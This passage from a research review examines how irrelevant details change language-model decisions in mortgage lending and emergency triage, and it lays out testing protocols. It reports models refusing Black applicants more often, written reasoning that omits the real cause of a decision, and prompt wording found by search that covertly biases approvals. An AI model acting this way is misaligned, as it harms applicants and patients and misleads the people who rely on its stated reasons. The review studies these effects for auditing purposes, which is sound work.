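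GPT-4 Turbo's gaps were wider for riskier applicants. For someone with a credit score of 654, Bowen and colleagues estimate an approval gap of 13.3 percentage points and a rate gap of 0.47 points. On an average-sized loan of $334,000, that rate gap would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. A wider approval gap at low scores fits the threshold model, since these applicants are closer to being refused.

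Most of the disparity came from a penalty for Black applicants. Labelling an applicant white raised GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 0.8 percentage points relative to applications that did not mention race, while labelling an applicant Black lowered them by 7.7. Hispanic applicants had smaller disadvantages. Seventy-year-olds got rates 0.17 points higher than 30-year-olds, and there was no significant difference between men and women.

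Removing the race label may not remove racial disparities, because other details can hint at race. When applications had distinctively Black or white names instead of a label, those with Black names had approval rates 1.3 percentage points lower and interest rates 0.10 percentage points higher. Placing the applicant in the city with the state's largest share of Black residents, instead of the smallest, raised the interest rate by 0.06 percentage points but did not significantly change approvals.

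Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants. Its refusals often cited the mention of race. A lender that counted only completed decisions would miss this difference.

Bowen and colleagues ran the main experiments in April 2024, and all eight models are now several generations old. We can infer little about current models from the size of the gaps, but the method would work on any of them.

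### Telling the model to be unbiased

When the researchers then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. In credit-score terms, the interest-rate gap fell from about 31 points to about 14.

An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. Both instructions still helped more than the one in the medical exam study, where telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

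The first instruction also had the side effects of lowering white applicants' interest rates by 0.11 points on average and making the rates slightly less sensitive to credit score. A lender that adds such an instruction therefore has to recheck the model's ordinary decisions as well as the gap it wanted to close. Testing only yes-or-no approvals is not enough, because the instruction seemed to work completely until the researchers looked at the interest rates.

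To check whether race could help a model predict default, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved mortgages to later repayment records. They found no significant difference in missed payments between Black and white borrowers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points either way. Stating race in the prompt clearly affected the interest rates GPT-4 Turbo gave. Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 percentage points higher than white borrowers' when the prompt stated race, after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the home's value. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was 0.06 points and not statistically significant.

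### A newer test with the opposite result

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on applications for a $10,000 loan. Every applicant had an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680 and no late payments in the past five years. The applicants differed only in race, gender, age, citizenship and education, with two options for each. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve).

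| Comparison | Difference in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | +0.94 | +0.31 to +1.58 |
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | +0.26 to +0.81 |
| Degree instead of no degree | +1.54 | +0.66 to +2.42 |
| Old instead of young | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Non-Western instead of Western citizen | −0.61 | −1.27 to +0.06 |

White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 75.87, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 78.81. Overall, the effect of race was the reverse of what Bowen and colleagues found. Fourteen of the 18 models rated Black applicants higher than white applicants, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower.

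The newer models may have different biases from the 2024 models, but the task also changed. Chupilkin asked about a small personal loan instead of a mortgage, and described the applicant in a sentence instead of a list. Running both sets of prompts on the same models would show which difference matters. All the credit ratings are also for applicants with the same finances, so they don't show whether the effects grow for riskier applicants, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

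It is hard to judge from the study whether a gap of 0.94 points out of 100 is small. Chupilkin kept the credit score at 680 throughout, so the gap can't be converted into points of credit score. If raising the score from 680 to 700 added only one point to the rating, the gap would be substantial.

The practical effect also depends on how a lender uses the rating. Suppose a lender divides the scale into tiers with a cutoff every ten points. Adding 2.94 points, the gap between the highest and lowest groups, leaves an applicant rated 75 in the same tier but moves one rated 78 past the cutoff at 80. If ratings were spread evenly, a shift of 2.94 points would change the tier of about 29% of applicants, and a shift of 0.94 points would change the tier of about 9%.

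Individual ratings can also jump by more than the average shift. Chupilkin recorded ratings as whole numbers, so a difference of 0.94 could mean that nearly every rating rose by one point, or that about a fifth of them rose by five. A one-point rise would matter only to applicants one point below a cutoff, but a five-point rise could lift someone from 75 to 80. A lender that uses tiers therefore needs to count tier changes directly.

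### Is a borrower's story evidence?

Race is a distractor in a credit decision because the law bars lenders from considering it. A borrower's account of why they need a loan is harder to classify, because it can contain facts missing from the numerical data, and even its writing style can predict repayment. Wu and colleagues review earlier studies that used features such as word length and spelling mistakes to predict default.

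Borrowers can now ask a chatbot to rewrite a loan request. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, studied how this might affect lending. They took 231,144 loan requests posted on the US lending site Prosper in 2007 and 2008 and had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions to make them more likely to attract funding. Human readers found the new versions better written and were more willing to lend.

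The rewritten stories were less useful for telling good borrowers from bad ones, probably because they sounded more alike. Cong and colleagues trained a model to imitate lenders' decisions and then gave it the rewritten requests. When the simulated lenders kept their old habits, their false positive rate (the share of bad loans they funded) more than doubled, rising by 8.31 percentage points, and their return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When they learned from the rewritten requests and relied more on figures such as credit scores, the return recovered to 20.6%.

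The simulations are based on loans from around the 2008 financial crisis, and Prosper no longer uses borrowers' stories, so the exact figures won't apply to a lender today. But the general problem is likely to remain. A detail that predicted default when people wrote for themselves may stop predicting it once most of them use the same writing tools.

A lender shouldn't necessarily use the text just because it is predictive, either. Cong and colleagues cite research that links spelling mistakes to traits associated with lower income, so a model that penalizes bad spelling may be penalizing poverty or a lack of schooling. A lender could check a statement such as "I lost my job last week" and accept it as evidence, but still treat the spelling as a distractor.

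Polishing sometimes makes a text more informative, as when Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT analyse and rewrite loan officers' assessments of small businesses. In most cases the new versions predicted default better than the originals. ChatGPT's comments on the borrower's risk of falling behind on payments contributed most to the improvement. ChatGPT was analysing risk for the lender in that study, whereas the Prosper rewrites were meant to make the borrower's request more persuasive.

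## Why does text that should not count change the chosen level?

To choose a triage level, a model has to estimate how ill the patient is, apply some standard for how much risk warrants each level, and give the result in the required format. A relative's remark could interfere with any of these steps, and the changed answer alone would not show which one. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time, often without adding a distractor, so the explanations in the table are unconfirmed, and more than one may be right.

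| Explanation | What the distractor changes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes the text as evidence | Its estimate of the risk | The stated probability moves along with the decision |
| Unstated priorities | The amount of risk at which it acts | Decisions shift in one direction while the stated probability stays the same |
| Answer selection | The step from judgement to answer | The effect depends on the answer format or the order of the options |
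| Hidden influence | Internal information that the reply does not mention | Paired cases get different decisions, and the written reasoning gives other grounds |
| Distraction during reasoning | The working before the answer | The effect grows or shrinks with the amount of reasoning |

### How costs set a referral threshold

Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a patient needs emergency care. Whether it should send the patient to hospital depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative), $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unnecessary visit (a false positive) and $p$ the probability of an emergency. The expected cost of staying at home is $pC_{FN}$, and the expected cost of going to hospital is $(1-p)C_{FP}$. Going is the cheaper choice when

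$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

where $r=C_{FN}/C_{FP}$ is the cost ratio. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the patient should go. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the patient should stay at home. Two doctors could therefore agree on the 20% and still give opposite advice.

Most triage prompts don't state a cost ratio, but a model's decisions imply one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred this ratio for six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department in another. They fitted a logistic model to find the single threshold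 that best explained the decisions. For example, a model that answers yes whenever its own estimate is above 25% has a cost ratio of 3.

The four models in the main analysis ranked patients well, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on ROC-AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for loans, but their decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28% unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to priorities, since all the models ranked patients accurately by how sick they were.

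That conclusion is based on few patients. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis are 16 versions of each of four vignettes, so the ROC-AUC measures how well the models ranked those four vignettes above 32 others. When the researchers added textbook emergencies and counted borderline patients as emergencies, the ROC-AUC was 0.88 to 0.94.

The default cost ratios differed widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning, but all of them gave moderate to strong weight to safety. This may still be consistent with a service that missed half the emergencies, because the ratios compare a model's decisions with its own probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. A model that underestimates risk can refer everyone whose risk it estimates at above 15%, which looks cautious, and still miss patients who need help.

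Yamin and colleagues then stated the costs in the prompt, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range. The two Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than the instructions called for. With reasoning off or at its minimum, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved.

Instructing GPT-5-mini, the small model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, to use a ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50% without adding unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold usually adds some unnecessary referrals, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probability estimates. ChatGPT Health had caught fewer emergencies than a single threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught at the same rate of unnecessary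 referrals, so no single threshold can explain the shortfall.

### Does a distractor change the estimate or the threshold?

Unstated priorities explain why models make different errors on the same cases, but they explain why an added remark changes an answer only if the remark changes the priorities. Suppose a model refers patients whose estimated risk is above 9%, and it estimates one patient's risk at 12%. Reassurance from the patient's brother could prevent the referral either by lowering the estimate to 7% or by raising the threshold to 15%.

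Decisions alone can't separate these two possibilities. If $s$ is the model's evidence of an emergency, $c$ is its threshold and the remark subtracts $\delta$ from the evidence, then

$$s-\delta>c\quad\text{is the same condition as}\quad s>c+\delta$$

Asking for the probability in a separate query could show whether the remark changes the model's estimate or its decision threshold. If the estimate falls when the remark is present, the model is using the remark as evidence. If the estimate stays the same and only the decisions change, the threshold has moved. Yamin and colleagues collected probabilities and decisions for vignettes with and without the remark and released the data, so someone could make this comparison without a new experiment.

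The method works only if the probability a model states is the one that guides its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's decision helped predict the patient's true condition after accounting for its stated probability. It did, so the decisions drew on information missing from the stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Asking a model about its priorities is less reliable. All the models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions.

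A distractor might also leave the average threshold alone and make the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a separate measure for each:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of emergencies the model refers, $F$ is the share of other patients it refers, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ measures discrimination, or how well the model tells emergencies from other patients, and $c$ is the threshold on this scale. Suppose a model refers 90% of emergencies and 20% of other patients. If a remark lowers these shares to 80% and 10%, $d'$ stays at 2.12 while $c$ rises from −0.22 to +0.22, so only the threshold has changed. If the remark instead lowers the share of emergencies referred to 80% and leaves the other share at 20%,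 $d'$ drops to 1.68, which means the model has become worse at telling the patients apart.

Prompts can move the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompts designed to bias models' judgements of texts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move both ways, the threshold shifted reliably in all 14 and discrimination in only three. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering had a similar effect on a model that assessed damage to buildings. A plea or a mention of a frightened relative might therefore change how much risk a triage model accepts, but neither study tested this.

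A changed threshold can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's changed answers. A higher threshold can only make advice less urgent, but some answers became more urgent with the reassuring remark. Claude Opus 4.6's shift away from emergency care in the ketoacidosis case fits either a higher threshold or a lower estimate of risk.

Some evidence suggests that models take confident remarks as facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge the work of other AI systems. A note asserting that a fault was present changed the verdict far more than a note asking the judge to check for one. The effect was larger when the note was more decisive and when it came from a domain expert. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of the same length.

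If triage works the same way, "my brother is a doctor" should have little effect on the chosen level, but adding "and says it's definitely nothing serious" should have a large one. This would also explain why a confident expert-style statement did more damage than a misleading fact in the text-only radiology questions. Researchers could test whether the assertion changes a triage model's estimate by comparing such pairs of remarks and asking for the probability separately.

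### Choosing the answer

A model could also judge the patient correctly and then choose the wrong option. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models: two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models triaged 60 vignettes twice with the same clinical details, once by picking a letter from A to D and once in free text.

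Free text raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the larger one's by 10.0. It lowered Qwen's by 6.7, which is small enough to be due to chance. In 29 of the 35 cases where only one format gave an acceptable answer, the two answers were one level apart. These differences look like small shifts near a cutoff, as in the threshold model described earlier.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the numbers inside a model whether the correct answer included emergency care. The table shows the probes' ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

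| Model | Reading the case, letter format | Reading the case, free text | About to answer, letter format | About to answer, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

Urgency was almost perfectly readable while the models processed the case and harder to read just before they answered, though the drop was not statistically clear for the smaller Gemma model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the effect of format probably arises when the model turns its assessment into an answer.

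The probes support this only weakly. Readability fell by similar amounts in both formats, so the fall doesn't explain why the formats led to different answers. The close match between formats while the models read the case was also partly guaranteed, because these models process text from left to right and the answer instructions came after the case. Just before Qwen answered, its probe did no better than guessing, yet Qwen picked an acceptable letter 75% of the time. Information about urgency probably reached the answer by a route the probe missed.

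A probe can show that information is present inside a model, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered the internal features most closely linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

Their simplest experiment provides better evidence that the answer step matters. When they matched the letters to the recommendations in all 23 other possible orders, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. The original order of the options was itself a distractor that had changed the model's answers.

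The same method could test whether a relative's remark interferes with answer selection or changes the model's view of the patient. If it interferes with selection, its effect should change when the options are reordered or when the model answers in free text. If it changes the model's view, the effect should persist in both cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied only the format, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

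### Influence that the output does not show

A detail can also leave decisions unchanged in one test when it could still affect them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, so an ordinary fairness test would find nothing wrong.

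Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the model's internal state while it processed an application. In the middle layers, a strong shift towards the pattern for Black-named applicants turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants into refusals. The reverse shift had much less effect on decisions for Black-named applicants. In Qwen2.5-14B, shifting the internal state mainly changed decisions for Black-named applicants instead.

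These results show that the model's decisions can respond to the internal difference, but not that they normally do. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the groups, and at its natural size the difference had no measurable effect on approvals. A large enough push in many directions might produce refusals. When Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, far fewer decisions flipped. But those differences were much smaller, so the pushes were also weaker. A fairer comparison would use pushes of equal size.

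Their experiment with prompts is closer to what could happen at a bank. Another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. With the most effective instruction, the approval rate was 37.6% for White-named applicants and 10.0% for Black-named applicants, but that instruction told the model to consider the applicant's name. Another instruction asked for "Professional Pedigree" without mentioning names, and the rates were 15.6% and 7.8%. Rewording a prompt could therefore make a lender's fair results unfair.

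A detail may have a hidden influence that affects decisions only when something else in the prompt triggers it, which can explain why the detail matters in one test and not in another. In other cases, the decisions visibly shift, but the model's explanation leaves out the cause. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026, *Biases in the Blind Spot*) looked for such cases in seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether the model cited it as a reason.

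Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of replies cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one reply and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, also mostly without citing the tone.

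A language model wrote the altered applications. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out many that differed in more than the intended detail, but some may have remained. Even so, the religion example shows that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence for choosing between explanations, because a reader who saw only one of the two replies would conclude that debt had decided the case.

### Distraction during reasoning

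According to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), early studies of distractors in reasoning found in 2023 that irrelevant sentences could substantially lower accuracy on school arithmetic. Many newer models write out long working before they answer, which could give them time to identify a sentence as irrelevant, or more opportunities to use it.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and safety. The table shows the overall scores of three of the seven models tested.

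| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat history | Misleading text written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

The largest drop in the study, about 80% for a small DeepSeek model, partly reflects the scoring method. Lee and colleagues combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is near zero. An ordinary average of the same scores still falls by 45%.

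When a distractor resembled the question more closely, the models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that even without distractors, a model's longer attempts at a question tend to be less accurate than its shorter ones. A model may write more when an attempt is going badly.

Setting the amount of reasoning in advance gives better evidence. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, inserting irrelevant probabilities or computer code into questions as easy as counting an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but long reasoning lowered its accuracy to 85–90% on questions with probabilities and about 80% on questions with code. With longer reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3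 stayed steady on questions with probabilities and improved on those with code. Longer reasoning caused no such decline on the arithmetic test from 2023, so the harm depends on the task as well as the model.

In another task from the same paper, closer to credit grading, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including sixteen solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. A model grading loans without a stated rule might similarly rely more on weak predictors as it reasons for longer, and examples might help.

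Irrelevant text can also make reasoning too short. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote about a third as much reasoning as it did without the passages, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning slightly and lost no accuracy. In a closer analysis, other models took about as long to reach a first answer but did much less checking afterwards.

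The models' written reasoning mentioned the Shakespeare only in brief remarks dismissing it as irrelevant. A model can therefore say it is ignoring a passage while the passage changes how it works on the task. This makes it less reassuring that DeepSeek R1 explicitly rejected every emotional story in Chun and Elkins's study, but their evidence that decisions stayed the same on average doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

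The two patterns may have different causes. A distractor that resembles the question gives a model more to examine, while a long unrelated passage seems to reduce checking. A relative's remark is short and about the patient, so it is more like the distractor that resembles the question. Neither long nor short reasoning reliably protects a model from irrelevant text. A researcher could test whether reasoning is responsible for a triage shift by running the same paired cases at several fixed amounts of reasoning and seeing whether the flip rate changes relative to the noise floor at each setting. Moving the remark to a different place would also help test for the anchoring that Srirag and colleagues proposed.

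### Why explicit rules might protect a decision

Most of these explanations apply only when the decision leaves some room for judgement. A rule to refuse anyone with a credit score below 680 gives the threshold, so the model doesn't have to set its own. The rule also specifies which fact counts, so the model has no reason to use a hardship story.

Tests of formal logic suggest that many models can pick out the relevant rules in a crowded prompt. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested whether models could follow four linked rules hidden among irrelevant ones. Most models' accuracy was stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some models still got everything right with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell to 65% accuracy when there were 64. *QMFOL* (2026) also found that accuracy declined with more distractor rules, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost less than most of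 the others.

However, irrelevant rules differ from a plea or an expert's opinion. A model may also fail to apply a stated rule, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors in grading a borrower showed.

The protective effect of rules is still a hypothesis because the experiments with rules also differed from the others in other ways. Chun and Elkins's cases were mostly easy, their prompts told the models to ignore the stories, and the stories had their own labels. Any of these differences could explain why the average drift was small. Rules might also work only by making cases easier, which would move the cases away from the model's cutoff but leave the model just as sensitive to the story.

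To test directly whether written rules make a model less sensitive to distractors or only make cases easier, a researcher could use the same patients and remarks in two sets of prompts, one with a complete written rule and the other with only general guidance. The researcher would compare cases in which the model's answers to the neutral version were equally split under both prompts. If rules make the model less sensitive, the remark should cause fewer extra flips under the written rule even in these cases. If rules only make cases easier, it should cause as many extra flips under both prompts.

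## How can a hospital or lender test for and reduce these effects?

Model version, prompt wording and answer format all affected the results of earlier experiments, so a published study can't show whether irrelevant information will change the decisions of a particular hospital's or lender's system. Each organization has to test the system it plans to use, on records like its own, and repeat the test when the model or prompt changes.

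### The test, step by step

1. Collect real, anonymized cases, with similar numbers at every level. A random sample would contain too few of the rarest cases. Of 830 random visits to the Northern California hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, only about five would be level 1. Add boundary cases near each of the four cutoffs. For an overall figure, weight each group of cases by its share of ordinary arrivals or applications.
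2. Ask at least three clinicians or underwriters, working separately, whether each added sentence could change the correct level for that case under the written rules. Use only the sentences that all of them consider irrelevant. The same sentence can be irrelevant in one case and evidence in another. "She has not eaten since last night" means little for a cut finger but may matter for a patient with diabetes.
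3. Write two neutral passages for each distractor, similar in length and in the same place in the record. If the distractor is "Her brother thinks it is nothing serious", a neutral passage could be "Her brother parked near the main entrance."
4. Add evidence controls that, between them, change the correct answer to every level. In some of them, the relevant fact should come from a relative or from the applicant's own statement. Otherwise, a system that ignored everything these people said could pass.
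5. Decide how large an effect is tolerable before running anything.
6. Run each case four times at the settings of the live system: twice with the first neutral passage, once with the second and once with the distractor. The two identical prompts give the noise floor, and the two neutral passages show how often a harmless change of wording alters the level. Run the versions in random order, so that an update to the model partway through doesn't affect one version more than another.
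7. Report a transition matrix for each kind of distractor, and count moves towards more urgent and less urgent levels separately. Count refusals and unusable replies for each version as well.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model gives different levels for two neutral versions of a case 5% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a distractor that raises this to 8%. The number of distinct cases needed is about

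$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.0475+0.0736)}{0.03^2}\approx 830$$

where $p_0$ is 5% and $p_1$ is 8%. The values 1.645 and 0.842 give a one-sided test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Each case supplies one neutral pair and one distractor pair, and the formula treats the two pairs as independent. With 830 cases, the tester would expect about 42 flips in the neutral pairs and 66 in the distractor pairs.

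Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

| Assumption | Distinct cases needed |
|---|---|
| As above | About 830 |
| Two-sided test | About 1,060 |
| Four kinds of distractor, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | About 1,280 |
| The same cases tend to flip in both pairs (correlation 0.3) | About 590 |
| The tester already knows that the neutral rate is exactly 5% | About 380 |

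The last figure is tempting but unrealistic, because the neutral rate is itself an estimate.

The size of effect a hospital or lender tolerates should depend on the harm it could cause. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 level 2 patients a year, and the notes for 2,000 of them include a relative's opinion. If the hospital will accept at most ten patients a year moving to level 3 because of that opinion, its margin is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points. If harmless rewording moves 2.5% of level 2 patients to level 3, showing that the opinion adds less than 0.5 points would take about 12,000 distinct level 2 cases. Running each case more times would reduce this number, but few hospitals could have experts check thousands of cases. A hospital with such a strict margin therefore needs a safeguard that works even when a remark sways the model.

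### An audit with up to 50 irrelevant facts

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested how irrelevant facts affected four models' estimates of whether psychiatric patients would need hospital care. They invented 50 patients with 15 baseline facts each, then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour and favourite season, five at a time. They used four prompt styles: neutral, logical, focused on human impact, and a clinical style that told the model to act as an expert. They ran every combination five times, producing 44,000 answers.

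For each patient, they measured the absolute difference between the average risk score with the added facts and the average without them. They then tested whether this difference grew as they added more facts. The growth was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only eight were significant at the stricter threshold they had chosen to correct for multiple tests. The abstract's claim of a significant effect "across all models and prompts" is therefore too strong.

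The largest jump came with the first five facts, and Panda and colleagues conclude that even a little irrelevant information can make a model unreliable. But the difference from baseline is zero by definition before any facts are added, while two averages of five runs would differ by chance even with the same prompt, on average by about half the standard deviation of a single run. A second set of baseline runs would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

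The logical prompt generally produced the most instability and the clinical prompt the least. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt made the models give every fact a numerical weight, but the clinical prompt also required the weights to add up exactly, so this can't be the whole explanation. In their replies, models gave a driving licence a weight of +0.5 and being bilingual −0.5, though these weights may not reflect what influenced the score.

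Some of the added facts, such as relationship status, exercise and skipping breakfast, may have been relevant, since a psychiatrist could reasonably ask about them. Having clinicians agree beforehand that the facts were irrelevant would have avoided this problem. The study also used a numerical risk score, so it doesn't show how many patients would have moved from one level to another.

### Summaries and extracted facts

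A distractor can't directly influence the choice of level if an earlier step removes it. One option is to turn the original note into a short summary or a set of fields, such as the main complaint and vital signs, and give the model only that.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of input for nine open models, using 353 visits to a children's emergency department. The table shows how often three of the models disagreed with the nurse's ESI level, and how often Qwen2.5-7B chose a less urgent level than the nurse did.

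| Input | Qwen2.5-7B, any disagreement | Qwen2.5-7B, less urgent | MedGemma-27B-IT, any disagreement | GPT-OSS-120B, any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | 59.4% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 82.7% |
| Summary of the note | 51.7% | 20.7% | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Fields from staff | 61.4% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 76.7% |
| Fields from a model | 56.7% | 8.7% | 64.5% | 79.3% |
| Summary of staff's fields | 52.6% | 21.0% | 48.2% | 63.1% |
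| Summary of model's fields | 56.3% | 8.5% | 53.6% | 69.3% |

Compared with the original note, summaries reduced disagreement for eight of the nine models, though only slightly for MedGemma-27B-IT. Fields from staff increased disagreement for seven. Aljohani and colleagues suggest that the fields lost clues from the patient's story. They also say that fields from a model worked worse than fields from staff, but in their figures, fields from a model worked better for Qwen2.5-7B and MedGemma-27B-IT.

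For Qwen2.5-7B, the summary reduced over-triage but more than tripled under-triage. A hospital that cares most about missed emergencies might prefer the original note, even though the summary gives better overall accuracy.

A physician compared 50 summaries with the original notes and judged 45 faithful. Most of the other five left something out, and none contained invented clinical facts. With a sample this small, the true share of unfaithful summaries could be from about 3% to 22%.

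Aljohani and colleagues measured how each input affects accuracy, but they didn't add distractors, so their results don't show whether any input protects the decision from them. A summarizing model might drop the brother's opinion, or it might describe the symptoms as milder because of it. A tester therefore has to put the distractor in the original note and check both the summary and the final triage level.

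Aljohani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on practice cases from the ESI handbook and on summaries of the hospital's own past visits. The training had ten stages of about 11,700 summaries each, and disagreement was lowest, at 25.9%, after six or seven. But training on nurses' decisions can also teach a model the nurses' mistakes. Physicians agreed with the nurse's level in only 74% of the first 100 cases they reviewed.

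### Leaving fixed thresholds to ordinary code

When the rules are numerical, a language model only needs to extract the numbers. For the applicant in the invented credit scheme, it would extract a score of 672, a debt ratio of 38.5% and one late payment, and a few lines of ordinary code would assign tier 3. A hardship story could then change the tier only by changing one of the three extracted numbers, which staff can check against documents.

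The telephone-triage study by Janiszewski and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the outcome. It supports a similar division of work, although its cases favoured that method.

However, the code ignores anything its rules don't mention, even if it's relevant. If an applicant writes "I lost my job last week", the income on last month's payslip can be extracted correctly but is out of date. The extraction form therefore needs a field for evidence that a number is wrong or out of date, and a person should review any application where this field is filled in. A distractor could trigger this review by mistake, but that would delay the decision, not put the applicant in the wrong tier.

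In triage, code can enforce the rule about fever in very young babies and flag abnormal vital signs. The code shouldn't raise every patient with an abnormal vital sign to level 2, because the ESI's limits for vital signs only prompt a review.

### Instructions and repeated runs

Telling a model to ignore a detail is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias only partly corrected its mortgage decisions, and a similar instruction didn't clearly help on medical exam questions.

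A broad instruction can also make a model ignore relevant evidence. If a hospital tells a model to ignore relatives, the model may disregard a mother's report that her child is confused. It would be safer for the hospital to tell the model to use what relatives have observed but not their opinion of the urgency. The hospital can then use evidence controls to check that the model still responds to those observations.

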